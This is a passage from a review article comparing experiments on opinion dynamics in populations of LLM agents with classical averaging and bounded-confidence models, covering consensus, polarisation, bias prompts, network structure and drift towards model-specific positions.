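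The widest opinion gaps would be hard to interpret because only agents at 0.05 and 0.95 are 0.90 apart. A low weight at that distance could mean that agents ignore distant opinions, or that agents with extreme opinions are stubborn towards everybody. To tell which, we would need to check whether the extreme agents also resist peers with similar opinions. Fits of distance-dependent weights to whole discussions, such as those by Probine and colleagues, provide only indirect evidence, because several neighbours influence an agent at once.

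### From single exchanges to populations

Dhayalkar also had the models interact in 640 populations of 12 agents, each run for eight rounds. The networks were complete (any two agents could meet), rings, stars (one central agent tied to all the others) and small-world networks (rings with a few shortcuts). In each round, every agent read one neighbour's current estimate, always in the neutral wording, and updated its own. The populations discussed four of the claims, including the myths that people use only 10% of their brains and that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

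The distance between the highest and lowest opinion grew in 5.9% to 25.6% of rounds, depending on the model, which cannot happen under DeGroot or bounded-confidence averaging. The final opinion depended mostly on the model. On the two myths, Llama's populations ended at an average credence of 0.14 and Gemma 3's at 0.79. Final credence on the myths differed by up to 0.82 between models, but by at most 0.11 between networks of the same model.

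Dhayalkar simulated populations of 10,000 agents because running real ones would have cost too much. For each model, claim and wording, he turned the 49 measured responses into a table of updates. The simulation interpolated between the grid points and ran for 30 rounds, with each agent hearing one random neighbour per round. In a check on the method, the tables predicted single steps of the real 12-agent populations better than DeGroot averaging, whose error was 1.3 to 4 times as large.

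Each model had 1,620 runs, on 27 networks with different starting average opinions and different shares of stubborn agents, whose opinions always stayed at 0.95. The starting average had almost no effect on the final average for Llama and the two smallest Qwen models. For the 7B Qwen model, Mistral and the two Gemma models, raising the starting average by 0.1 raised the final average by only 0.02 to 0.05. In the Deffuant model, the final average would rise by 0.1.

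Populations of four of the eight models ended up believing the myths. This happened on every type of network for the two smallest Qwen models, and in 83% of runs for Qwen2.5 7B and 88% for Gemma 3. The last two results are surprising because both models moved slightly down on false claims in the single exchanges, by an average of 0.025 and 0.015 respectively. The difference may arise because the single exchanges covered all 15 myths and the simulations only two. It could also arise because the average covers the whole grid, while a population spends most of its time in one part of it.

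The wording of peers' messages also affected final opinions. With the same network, starting opinions and sequence of meetings, the 3B Qwen model's final average was 0.61 when peers sounded unsure and 0.30 when they sounded certain. A long-winded neutral message tested whether length alone could explain such differences. For Llama, it led to almost the same final average as the short neutral message (0.542 and 0.543), while the certain wording led to 0.350. None of these messages contained an argument, and wording would have more room to matter in messages that did.

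### Agreement and polarisation in the large runs

Dhayalkar counted a run as consensus if the standard deviation of the final opinions was below 0.12, and as polarised if more than 20% of agents were below 0.33 and more than 20% were above 0.67. In bounded-confidence models, these outcomes are defined by the number of clusters instead. A population split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 has two clusters, but its standard deviation is 0.1, so Dhayalkar's definition counts it as consensus.

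For the six models for which Dhayalkar gives figures, between 90.7% and 100% of runs without stubborn agents ended in consensus. The paper does not list the shares of polarised runs, but they can be at most 9.3% for these models. This does not by itself rule out a low confidence bound, which would be expected to produce several clusters, because agents that all drift to the same position will agree even if they ignore each other. A low bound could also lead to consensus if the starting opinions were close together.

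When 10% of agents were stubborn, the consensus rate fell from 90.7% to 16.7% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 100% to 0% for Llama, but only from 100% to 83.3% for Gemma 3. The final average opinion moved by at most 0.15, so Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents divide a population without persuading it.

The definitions of consensus and polarisation may explain part of this. If a tenth of the agents stay at 0.95 and all the others agree on opinion m, the standard deviation is 0.3 × (0.95 − m), which is above 0.12 whenever m is below 0.55. So if the standard deviation includes the stubborn agents, a run can fail the test for consensus even though the other 90% agree perfectly. The stubborn tenth is also too small to make the run count as polarised, which would explain why Dhayalkar saw no increase in polarisation for the 3B Qwen model.

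### Does the network really not matter?

The title of Dhayalkar's paper says that network topology, the pattern of ties, does not matter. The main evidence is a statistical analysis relating the final averages in the large runs to the network's mean degree and algebraic connectivity. Algebraic connectivity is zero if a network has disconnected parts and is higher the harder the network is to cut in two. For all eight models, these two measures on their own explained 0% of the differences in the final average.

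The Deffuant model would give the same result, because it preserves the average opinion on any network. The network does affect the clusters and the number of agents outside them. In the DeGroot model, algebraic connectivity predicts how fast agents agree, but when the weights preserve the average, it does not predict which opinion they agree on. An analysis of the final average therefore cannot show that the network has no effect on clusters.

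The choice of networks also limits the claim. The large runs used small-world, random and scale-free networks with fixed ties. They did not test networks with separate communities, where most ties are within groups and few connect them, or networks whose agents can cut ties. These are the networks we would most expect to keep opinions apart. The analysis does show that the classical theory fails in another way. The starting average and the share of stubborn agents together explained at most 23% of the differences in the final average, whereas in a Deffuant population without stubborn agents the starting average alone would explain all of them.

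In another experiment, whether agents reached unanimity depended on their network and their starting answers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, placed 100 agents on ten different networks and asked them, yes or no, whether their feelings about green energy were positive because of its financial benefits. When 80% of agents started with no, all ten networks reached unanimity in every run, usually within four or five rounds. When 80% started with yes, the share of runs that reached unanimity ranged from all of them on a simple lattice to none of ten on three networks, including the one where any two agents could meet.

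Their measurements of single agents help explain this. On this question, an agent typically switched from yes to no when 55% of its peers disagreed, but from no to yes only when 95% did. In the fully connected network, an agent in a 20% minority sees about 81% of its peers disagree. That is enough to change a yes but not a no, so a minority that says no survives. On sparser networks, some members of that minority have almost no allies among their neighbours, so they see enough disagreement to switch.

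### Do models respond to the opposite opinion?

The same study provides some evidence against a strict confidence bound. To measure single agents, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert told a model, mostly Gemini 1.5 Flash, that it had previously answered yes or no. They then told it how many of its ten peers had answered the opposite and asked for a final answer. They used 45 questions and repeated each condition 30 times.

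The chance of a switch was low when few peers disagreed, rose steeply around a threshold, and then levelled off. For Gemini, the threshold on green energy was between 62% and 93% of peers, depending on the direction of the switch and on whether the question asked about a value, a belief, an attitude, an opinion or an intention. GPT-4o mini switched more easily, with a threshold of about 40% to 50%.

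If we treat yes as 1 and no as 0, any two agents who disagree are as far apart as the scale allows. A bounded-confidence agent with a bound below 1 would ignore its opponents, no matter how many there were, but these models clearly did not. This evidence is limited because a model that answers yes may be only slightly in favour, which would make the true gap smaller, and because the prompt told the models to take their peers' answers into account.

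The S-shaped curve describes the effect of the number of opponents, not the distance of their opinions, so it is not a confidence bound, though it may look like one. Ordinary averaging can produce a similar threshold when the only possible answers are yes and no. An agent that averages its own answer equally with those of ten peers and rounds the result switches when six of the ten disagree. Gemini mostly needed more opposition than this and GPT-4o mini less.

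For questions about attitudes, Gemini switched from yes to no when 63% of peers disagreed, but from no to yes only when 93% did. This difference is harder to reconcile with either the DeGroot or the bounded-confidence model, because in both an agent moves toward yes as easily as toward no.

### Why averaging sometimes fits well

Other experiments have found that language models come close to simple averaging. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 with the Hegselmann–Krause rule, in which each agent averages all opinions within its bound. The researchers gave 20 or 50 agents personas and opinions on free markets and planned economies. Each agent wrote a post, read its neighbours' posts and stated its new position. A further prompt turned that position into a number from −5 to 5. The researchers ran the mathematical model for 20 steps and,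 at each step, compared its next opinions with the language models'.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the language models' answers were typically about 0.1 away from the prediction, compared with about 0.3 for agents with random opinions. The models' answers were on the wrong side of the debate in 3% to 16% of updates.

But this experiment doesn't show whether the models have a confidence bound of their own, because the researchers built one in. Their program removed all posts from neighbours whose opinions were more than ε away before the model read anything, and the prompt told the model to give every remaining post equal consideration. The experiment does show that a model can roughly average the opinions in a handful of posts when asked to.

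With wide bounds, an agent that always answered "neutral" sometimes matched the mathematical model better than the language models did, because opinions in that model gather near the centre. In one case with 50 agents, the neutral agent was off by 0.4 points and Llama 3 by 2.0. The language models had a clear advantage only with narrow bounds, when the population stays divided.

Small changes to the prompts had large effects. In the prompt that scored the agents' texts, Ju and colleagues originally asked whether the author supported a particular economic system. When they instead asked which system the author supported, the share of updates on the wrong side rose from 11.8% to 44.0% for Llama 2 on a fully connected network. Only the scoring prompt had changed, so an apparent change in how agents influence each other can come from how researchers measure their opinions.

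Newer models have also behaved much like averagers in small discussions. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, five agents running on the same model started with different stances. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule, which combines averaging with a pull towards each agent's first opinion, described most of the discussions well. The fit was best for DeepSeek V3 and worst for Mistral Large. The rule has no cut-off beyond which agents ignore an opinion, so a good fit makes a cut-off unlikely at the distances that occurred in those discussions.

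These results conflict with Dhayalkar's less than they seem to. Dhayalkar also found that averaging predicts single steps reasonably well, and that serious errors appear only when small biases build up over many rounds. Ju and colleagues reset the agents to the mathematical model's opinions after every step, so they could not have seen this build-up. The topics differed too. A model that has learned that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon may return to that view whatever its peers say, but a question about economic systems has no correct answer to return to.

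Model size may also matter, since Dhayalkar's models had at most 9 billion parameters. Among these, however, larger models were not consistently closer to averaging. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model left the range of opinions less often than the 7-billion-parameter one. The method needs the models' token probabilities, which companies often do not fully provide for their largest models, so comparing them with those would require a different way of measuring opinions.

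### What people do

Researchers who ran the direct test on people did not find a sharp cut-off either. In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) asked 89 students for their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, showed them one other person's opinion, and asked again. Across 617 exchanges, the students moved further towards the other person's opinion the more they disagreed with it. The fitted curve implies an average shift of about 10 points for a gap of 50 and about 19 points for a gap of 90, roughly a fifth of the gap in both cases.

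Averaging predicts this. A bound that varied from person to person would not explain it, because fewer people would respond as the gap widened, so the average share would fall. *A data-informed bounded-confidence opinion dynamics model* simulates agents that update their opinions according to these data. It notes that this method leaves no role for the agents' uncertainties, which set the bounds in some versions of the Deffuant model.

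In a second experiment, Takács and colleagues tested whether people shift their opinions away from those of someone they dislike. Each of 100 students met a series of partners. In just over half of the 850 exchanges, the researchers tried to make the student like the partner less, for example by revealing that the partner had acted selfishly in a game. After seeing the partner's opinion, students moved away from it in 9% of these exchanges, compared with 7% of the others. In most exchanges of both kinds, they didn't change their opinion.

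Other experiments suggest that influence weakens gradually as opinions get further apart. *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) reports a study in which Dutch Facebook users read arguments on development aid and tax deals. The estimated weight of an argument was 0.22 for people who already agreed with it and fell steadily to zero at a gap of about 80% of the scale. Beyond that gap, the estimates suggested repulsion, but the evidence was weak. In a second study, which used arguments written by other participants, opinions changed no more than in a control group that read none.

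People also change their opinions when nobody tries to influence them. In the experiment behind *Deriving An Opinion Dynamics Model From Experimental Data* (2022), asking people for their opinion shifted it, at least on unfamiliar topics, and other participants had very little influence. A control condition without a peer is therefore as necessary with people as with language models. In the same experiment, people with extreme opinions changed them much less than people with neutral ones. The widest gaps between opinions always involve someone near an end of the scale, so this resistance to change could easily be mistaken for a confidence bound.

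## Do LLM agents on a fixed network split into clusters?

With ordinary prompts, LLM agents on fixed networks usually end up on the same side of an issue, though often not at the position a bounded-confidence model predicts. Lasting camps have mostly appeared when researchers wrote a bias into the prompts, arranged the network so that agents who disagreed rarely interacted, or filtered what the agents could read.

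Nobody has measured a confidence bound for the agents in these experiments, so we cannot use the Deffuant model to predict how many clusters will form. But some of its predictions hold for any confidence bound ε. Agents who all agree never change their opinions, and the population's average opinion does not tend to drift in either direction. If both agents in a pair move, the variance (the average squared distance from that average) can only fall.

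### Ten agents who agree with the science

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with ten GPT-3.5 agents, any two of which could meet. Each agent had a persona with an age, an occupation, political views and an initial belief. The 15 topics all had known answers, and included whether global warming is a conspiracy and whether the sky is blue on a sunny day. In each of 100 steps, one random agent wrote a tweet. Another read it and described its own view, which a second language model scored from −2 to 2. Each agent therefore read about ten tweets in a run.

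Two agents started at each of the five scores, so the average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.49. When the agents discussed a false claim, the standard deviation fell to 0.60 and the average to −1.33, so most agents ended up rejecting the claim. When they discussed the corresponding true claim, the standard deviation fell to 0.66 and the average rose to 0.52. With a high confidence bound, a Deffuant population would also have converged, but its average would have stayed at 0 in both cases.

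Agreement in this experiment is weak evidence that the agents influenced each other, because agents who never met also moved towards the truth when Chuang and colleagues asked them for their opinion ten times. In another run, all ten agents started out convinced that global warming is a hoax and ended at an average opinion of −1.3. In a bounded-confidence model, they would have kept their starting opinion because nobody disagreed with them.

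### Does a bias prompt work like a lower ε?

Chuang and colleagues then prompted agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs. The weak prompt told agents to be "more likely to believe" supporting information and less likely to believe contradicting information. The strong prompt told them to believe only supporting information and "completely dismiss" the rest. This is the closest anyone has come to lowering ε by prompt. The table shows the final standard deviation, averaged over the 15 topics. Some agents kept a full record of what they had written and read, and others kept a running summary.

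| Memory and claim | No bias | Weak bias | Strong bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, false claim | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.24 |
| Full record, true claim | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.52 |
| Summary, false claim | 0.75 | 1.04 | 1.33 |
| Summary, true claim | 0.85 | 1.23 | 1.65 |

More bias led to more disagreement in all four rows. A bounded-confidence model predicts this order, but it also predicts jumps in disagreement as the confidence bound changes. The agents' starting opinions were spaced 0.25 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Deffuant model, agents with a bound below 0.25 can't influence anyone with a different opinion, so the standard deviation stays at 1.49. With a bound well above 0.5, it falls to about 0. Between those bounds, the result depends on which agents meet.

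Three prompts are too few to tell a jump from a smooth rise, and averaging over topics hides jumps. If agents given the weak prompt agreed on half of the topics and split on the other half, the average would look like a moderate response. Results for individual topic groups are less regular than the averages. For false claims about history, the weak prompt made almost no difference. The standard deviation was 0.81 with and without it when agents kept a full record, and 0.70 with it and 0.71 without it when they kept a summary.

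The weak prompt tells agents to discount opposing information, which resembles a weight that fades with distance, or a lower μ for opponents. Only the strong prompt describes a cut-off, which depends on which side a message supports rather than how far its author's opinion is from the agent's. This distinction makes little difference on a five-point scale, because two agents on the same side are at most 0.25 apart and two on opposite sides are at least 0.5 apart.

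If agents obeyed the strong prompt exactly, the four agents on each side would influence only each other and might converge, one side at −1.5 and the other at 1.5. The two neutral agents, who have no belief to defend, might stay at 0. The standard deviation would then be 1.41, in the middle of the range that Chuang and colleagues observed. So the split may mean little more than that GPT-3.5 mostly followed its instructions. The average still fell to about −0.9 on false claims, so it did not follow them perfectly.

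Chuang and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with GPT-4, the open model Vicuna and 20 agents, and found the same trends. But a better test would use more than three strengths of wording, count the clusters in every run, and measure the confidence bound each wording produces in single exchanges. The bounded-confidence model would then have to predict the number of clusters from the measured bound.

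### Agreement on questions without a correct answer

Those agents may have agreed only because the topics had a right answer. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) chose topics that people argue about, including Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism and remote work. Twenty Gemini 2.0 Flash agents talked for 80 rounds, mostly on random networks with one-way ties. Each began in favour, neutral or against. In every round, each agent read its own last message and its neighbours' last messages, then wrote a new one. GPT-5 nano scored each message on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

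The agents converged here too. In 315 runs, the final standard deviation averaged 0.083. In the runs about Bitcoin, it started at about 0.4 and fell exponentially to about 0.1.

Yazici and colleagues compared the agents' final opinions with the predictions of the DeGroot model, in which the group settles on an average of its starting opinions, weighted by how central each agent is in the network. The predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.32. When final opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, the predicted category was correct 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Discussions of Bitcoin tended to end with agents against it, even when a large majority had started in favour, and discussions of veganism tended to end with agents in favour.

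The DeGroot model did much better on the speed of agreement. It predicts that disagreement halves every

t½ = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights that agents give each other. It is near 0 when everybody listens to everybody equally and near 1 when information spreads slowly. At 0.7, disagreement should halve every two rounds, and at 0.9 every six or seven. The measured times closely matched this formula.

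These results are hard to reconcile with a low confidence bound. The Bitcoin runs started with a standard deviation of about 0.41, the same as a population divided equally between 0, 0.5 and 1. With a bound below 0.5, Deffuant agents at these three positions would never influence each other. A shared drift could bring the LLM agents together without any influence between them, but drift alone would not explain why they converged faster on denser networks.

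However, the prompts stated the DeGroot rule in words. They told each agent to give its own opinion a fixed weight, 80% for "self-confident" agents and 60% for "open-minded" ones, and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. In 108 further runs without these percentages, the average final standard deviation was twice as high, at 0.165. That average is consistent with one loose group in every run, two equal camps a third of the scale apart, or a mixture of runs in which the agents agreed and runs in which they split.

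### A close fit with few agents

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* seems to contradict the finding that agents miss the DeGroot consensus. Five agents discussed an invented question, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds, and a sentiment-analysis program scored their messages. Classical averaging rules fitted most of the discussions well. The DeGroot rule's fitting error, summed over the whole run, was only 0.009 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.11 for Qwen2.5, but 1.10 for Mistral Large.

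The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Yazici et al. wrote the weights into the prompts and predicted the outcome from the starting opinions, whereas He et al. estimated the weights from the completed discussion. For five agents, the DeGroot rule has 20 free weights, and a 20-round discussion supplies only 95 updates to fit them to. Many of these updates may not help estimate the weights, because once the agents agree, any set of weights predicts the next round perfectly. The DeGroot rule will therefore fit well when agents agree quickly, even if they follow some other rule in the first few rounds.

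He and colleagues also ran discussions in which the prompts kept reminding agents of their first opinions, and fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen rule to those discussions. The pull towards the first opinion was weak, ranging from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini. If every agent gave all five opinions equal weight, the differences between agents' opinions would shrink to between 2% and 18% of their starting size, so even the GPT-4o mini population would look like a single cluster.

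It is also unclear how widely the Friedkin–Johnsen rule applies. The rule implies that opinions stay within the range of the starting opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, a later study of how groups of models reach answers, tested this prediction.

According to *Hidden Anchors* (2026), opinions stay within the range only in model families whose agents are pulled back towards their own first opinion. In other families, agents are pulled towards a different position and their opinions leave the range.

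### Groups that move to one side

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, compared each group with the same agents working alone on contested topics, which none of the experiments described so far did. They ran 25 agents on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B for ten rounds. The topics were abortion, climate policy, immigration and whether politics should move to the left. Twelve agents started on each side and one started neutral. Gemma 2 9B scored the agents' texts on a seven-point scale from −1 to 1.

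The agents talked on three kinds of network. In the first, every agent read all the others. The second was a small-world network with six neighbours per agent. The third had two communities and six or seven neighbours per agent, and about four in five ties were within a community. For each group, Fadel and colleagues also ran the same 25 agents alone, each seeing only its own earlier texts.

The solo agents lost 44% of their variance on average, nearly all of it in the second round. Groups lost more than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 runs. The average loss was 86% when everybody read everybody, 82% with two communities and 70% on the small-world network. The runs ended as follows:

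| Final state | Runs |
|---|---|
| All agents hold exactly the same opinion | 21 |
| One side is empty, but opinions differ | 32 |
| The smaller side has one to six agents | 36 |
| Both sides have at least seven agents | 9 |
| The group kept at least as much variance as the solo agents | 10 |

Only two of the 108 runs ended with at least seven agents on each side holding a moderate or strong view, although a bound of about 0.2 would lead us to expect this kind of polarisation.

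In all 21 runs with complete agreement, every agent ended at the same end of the scale. A Deffuant population with a high bound would not have ended like this either, because the starting opinions averaged zero and it would have converged near neutral. The scoring may exaggerate how extreme the agents became, since Gemma usually chose the more extreme label when it disagreed with a human annotator, which happened for 38% of texts. But its label was within one step of the human label for 92.5% of texts, so it is unlikely to have placed many agents on the wrong side of the scale.

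Thirteen of the 25 agents were told to give more weight to information that supports their beliefs, much like the weak bias prompt of Chuang and colleagues. If we treat those agents as having a smaller confidence bound, the absence of camps is less surprising. In bounded-confidence models, a few open-minded agents can bring a mostly closed-minded population together, and here almost half the agents had no such instruction.

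The network had a modest effect. Opinions stayed more varied on the small-world network than when every agent read every other, but agents on the small-world network also had a quarter as many neighbours, so we don't know whether the pattern of ties or their number caused the difference. Neighbours seldom clustered by opinion. Of the 40 small-world and two-community runs that still had agents on both sides, only five had neighbours on the same side significantly more often than chance would predict. The two communities' final opinions differed significantly in one of 36 runs. We would expect little separation, because Fadel and colleagues assigned agents to communities without regard to opinion.

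### Networks that keep opponents apart

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) built networks of 100 agents with five levels of homophily, here the tendency to have ties to agents with the same starting opinion. At level 0, agents had ties only to agents with the opposite opinion. At 0.5, opinion did not affect ties, and at 1, new agents connected only to agents who shared their opinion.

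The agents debated the ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its crew has replaced every part. Each agent started out either strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing that it is the same ship, the two ends of a seven-point scale. In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard a random neighbour's argument and accepted, rejected or ignored it. Accepting moved the agent's opinion one point closer to the neighbour's, and rejecting moved it one point further away. Cau and colleagues ran each setting ten times with Llama 3.2 3B and ten times with Gemma 3 4B.

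The two groups start at opposite ends of the opinion scale, so a bounded-confidence model predicts that no agent will ever change its opinion if ε is below 1, whatever the network.

The Gemma agents behaved this way. An even split stayed even at every level of homophily, and a split of 90 to 10 stayed almost unchanged. With equal groups and homophily up to 0.75, the Llama agents instead left the ends of the scale and gathered mostly on the side of agreement. This took about 20 rounds when most ties crossed between groups, and longer when fewer did. At complete homophily, both extreme groups shrank more slowly and several opinions coexisted at the end.

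When only 10% of the Llama agents started out agreeing (an average opinion of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), "agree" still became the most common opinion on the network where agents had ties only to the opposite group. At homophily levels of 0.25 to 0.75, most opinions stayed on the side of disagreement.

The difference between Gemma and Llama does not show that only Gemma has a confidence bound. An agent at the end of the scale cannot move further away, so a Gemma agent there that rejected every argument would look the same as one that ignored them all. In a second set of runs, Cau and colleagues also told agents how opinions were distributed among their neighbours, and Gemma agents then moved readily on networks with many ties between groups. When most of its neighbours agreed with the statement under discussion, an agent that disagreed was almost certain to move towards an opponent who agreed.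 The opponent's opinion was no closer than before, so a fixed limit on distance cannot explain the change.

Segregation preserved disagreement in these runs. With homophily at 1, Gemma agents stayed evenly split, including when they knew their neighbours' opinions. But this doesn't require a confidence bound, because agents who never meet cannot influence each other under any rule.

Many Llama agents changed their opinions even in a completely segregated population, where agents meet only others who share their opinion. This is puzzling because, under the published algorithm, two agents with the same opinion never change when they meet. A few ties between the groups may have remained from the small starter network used to build the full one. The study used only one network for each level of homophily, so these ties could have affected all ten runs.

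### A direct comparison with a bounded-confidence model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, ran LLM agents and a bounded-confidence model on the same networks. An echo chamber is a part of a network where people mostly encounter opinions like their own. In the LLM simulations, 50 GPT-4o mini agents discussed euthanasia for 30 simulated days on a small-world, a scale-free and a random network. Each agent had a personality, a short-term memory of the day's conversations and a long-term memory that summarised earlier ones. At the end of each day, each agent stated its opinion in words and as a number from −2 to 2.

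Wang and colleagues use "polarisation" to mean the variance of agents' opinions, which is 0 if all agents agree and 4 if half of them are at each end of this scale. The table shows how much this variance changed from start to finish. The last column comes from *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the simulation and averaged five runs per network.

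| Network | Friedkin–Johnsen | Bounded confidence | LLM agents | LLM agents, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | −0.240 | −0.219 | +0.584 | +0.520 |
| Scale-free | −0.227 | +0.238 | +0.584 | +0.590 |
| Random | −0.221 | +0.002 | +0.936 | +0.460 |

The LLM agents moved further apart on every network, while the classical models changed little. Wang and colleagues conclude that the classical models do not reproduce polarisation well.

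The paper gives no values for the bounded-confidence model's ε and μ, and it reports only one result per network. The number of clusters depends mainly on ε, so one result at an unknown ε cannot show that the model produces too few clusters.

The results suggest an unusual setting. In the repeated simulation, the variance of opinions started at about 2.1, compared with the 1.3 expected if any value on the scale were equally likely. With an ε of half the scale, the Deffuant model predicts one large cluster, so the variance should fall by more than 1. Even two equal camps at −1 and 1 would have a variance of only 1. But the variance changed by only 0.002. A very low ε, a very low μ or a run that ended too early could explain this.

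The increase on the scale-free network is even stranger, because the variance cannot rise under the Deffuant rule on any network. But the paper's formula moves only one agent of the pair. Suppose five agents hold opinions of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with a variance of 2. If the agent at 1 moves halfway towards the agent at 2, which does not move, the variance rises to 2.24. This could happen often on a scale-free network, because many agents listen to the same few well-connected ones, who may hold extreme opinions.

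Part of the conclusion still holds despite these objections. A standard Deffuant population could not match the LLM agents at any ε, because the variance cannot rise when both agents compromise. But a Deffuant population with ε = 0.2 could well have formed two clear camps, which most people would call polarisation.

### The filter in the simulation

As in the experiment by Ju and colleagues, the program itself imposed a confidence bound on the LLM agents. To imitate social media feeds, it showed each agent only those neighbours whose opinions were within 2 points of its own, which is half the scale (ε = 0.5). With this bound, the Deffuant model predicts near-consensus in the middle, the opposite of what the agents did.

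Sarangi and colleagues tested how much the filter mattered on the scale-free network by changing it. The variance rose from 2.13 to 2.72 with the original filter and to 2.43 when agents saw neighbours at random, so about half of the increase depended on the filter. When agents mostly saw neighbours with very different opinions, the variance fell to 1.80.

This last result is some of the best evidence against a low confidence bound in a whole population. The agents ended up closer together than under either of the other two filters. If they had ignored distant opinions, they would have had almost nothing to respond to, and their opinions would have stayed where they were or drifted as they would have alone. Drift towards a favoured position can't easily explain the difference between the filters, because the model and the topic were the same in all three conditions.

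The comparison between networks is less reliable. Wang and colleagues argue that small-world and scale-free networks foster echo chambers and random networks resist them, because disagreement between neighbours fell on small-world and scale-free networks and rose on random ones. In the repeated simulation, disagreement fell by 0.36 on the scale-free network but rose slightly on the small-world network (by 0.02) and the random one (by 0.05), so the latter two differed very little.

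The language model mattered too. Sarangi and colleagues also built a version in which agents could post, reply, repost and like, as on Twitter. With GPT-4o mini, the variance reached 2.99 and agents' opinions resembled those of their neighbours, with a correlation of 0.41. With the small model Qwen3.5 4B, agents were nearly as divided, with a variance of 2.61, but they did not form like-minded neighbourhoods (the correlation was −0.11). A bounded-confidence population on a sparse network would normally form such neighbourhoods, because its agents only move towards their neighbours.

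### Predictions and outcomes

The table compares these results with the Deffuant model's predictions, with ε on a scale from 0 to 1. No study measured ε independently, so the table gives more than one prediction where it depends on ε.

| Condition | Bounded-confidence prediction | Observed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompts | One large cluster at the starting average if ε is above about 0.27, two or more if it is lower | Near-agreement, but often far from the starting average (Chuang and colleagues; Yazici and colleagues) |
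| Mild bias prompt for half the agents | Possibly one cluster, at or near the starting average | One side empty in 53 of 108 runs, two strong camps in only two (Fadel and colleagues) |
| Bias prompt for all agents | More clusters as ε falls, with jumps at certain values | More disagreement with a stronger prompt; three strengths are too few to reveal jumps (Chuang and colleagues) |
| Segregated network, agents start at opposite ends | No movement at any ε below 1, however many ties cross between the groups | Gemma agents stay put unless they know their neighbours' opinions; Llama agents move, and more slowly when fewer ties cross (Cau and colleagues) |
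| Filter that hides opinions more than half the scale away | One large cluster near the starting average, with falling variance | Rising variance on all three networks (Wang and colleagues; Sarangi and colleagues) |

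## Why do LLM agents drift towards one position, and what does drift do to clusters?

Discussions among LLM agents often end at a position that depends little on the agents' average starting position. A likely reason is drift, where all agents move towards a position that depends on the language model and the topic, whatever their neighbours write. Drift can bring two clusters together even if they never influence each other.

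### Measuring drift in a population

Probine and colleagues tried to separate drift from social influence by fitting equations to discussions they had recorded. They used small versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, three topics, and three kinds of random network: one in which all ties were equally likely, one in which some agents had many more ties than others, and one with communities. For each combination of model and topic, they fitted the equations to 24 runs and tested them on eight others.

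The fullest equation has four parts:

xᵢ(t+1) = λₙ Nᵢ(t) + λₛ xᵢ(t) + λ₀ xᵢ(0) + β b

Nᵢ(t) is the average opinion of agent i's neighbours, xᵢ(t) is agent i's current opinion, xᵢ(0) is its initial opinion, and b is a position that attracts all agents alike. The four weights add up to 1.

The researchers compared eight versions. Four were the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen rules, each with and without extra weight for like-minded neighbours. Two added drift to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, again with and without that extra weight. In the last two, agents drifted but ignored their neighbours.

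Drift made the biggest difference, and the last column of the table shows how much adding it to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule reduced the error in the predicted average opinion. The other columns show the fitted values of the full equation, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Model and topic | Neighbours (λₙ) | First opinion (λ₀) | Drift (β) | Target (b) | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, climate | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.308 | 0.35 | 14% |
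| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.172 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.371 | 0.57 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1, climate | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.309 | 0.68 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.289 | 0.85 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.261 | 0.60 | 88% |
| Qwen3, climate | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.200 | 0.54 | 56% |
| Qwen3, gun control | 0.051 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.64 | 66% |
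| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.172 | 0.002 | 0.220 | 0.49 | 60% |

The rest of the weight, 0.60 to 0.70, is on the agent's present opinion and depends on the length of a time step. The weight on the first opinion never exceeds 0.04, although the prompt reminded agents of their stance before every post. Neighbours have less weight than drift in all nine fits, and for some combinations an equation without neighbours predicted the test runs at least as well as one with them. In a check with 60 Llama agents discussing vaccines, including drift again reduced the error by 88%.

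But drift worsened predictions of how far apart the agents were, increasing the error in the variance of opinions by 6% to 21% in all nine combinations. The fits are therefore better evidence of where a population's average goes than of whether the population splits.

### Why the fits say little about a confidence bound

In three of the eight versions, a neighbour's weight shrinks with distance as e^(−γ × gap), a smooth version of a confidence bound. For Gemma 3 on climate, the fitted γ was 1.41, so a neighbour half the scale away counts 24% as much as one who fully agrees, and a neighbour at the opposite end counts 6% as much.

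This weighting reduced the error in the average by up to 15% when the equation left out drift, but changed it by at most 2%, sometimes for the worse, once drift was included. The weighting seems to have partly compensated for the missing drift.

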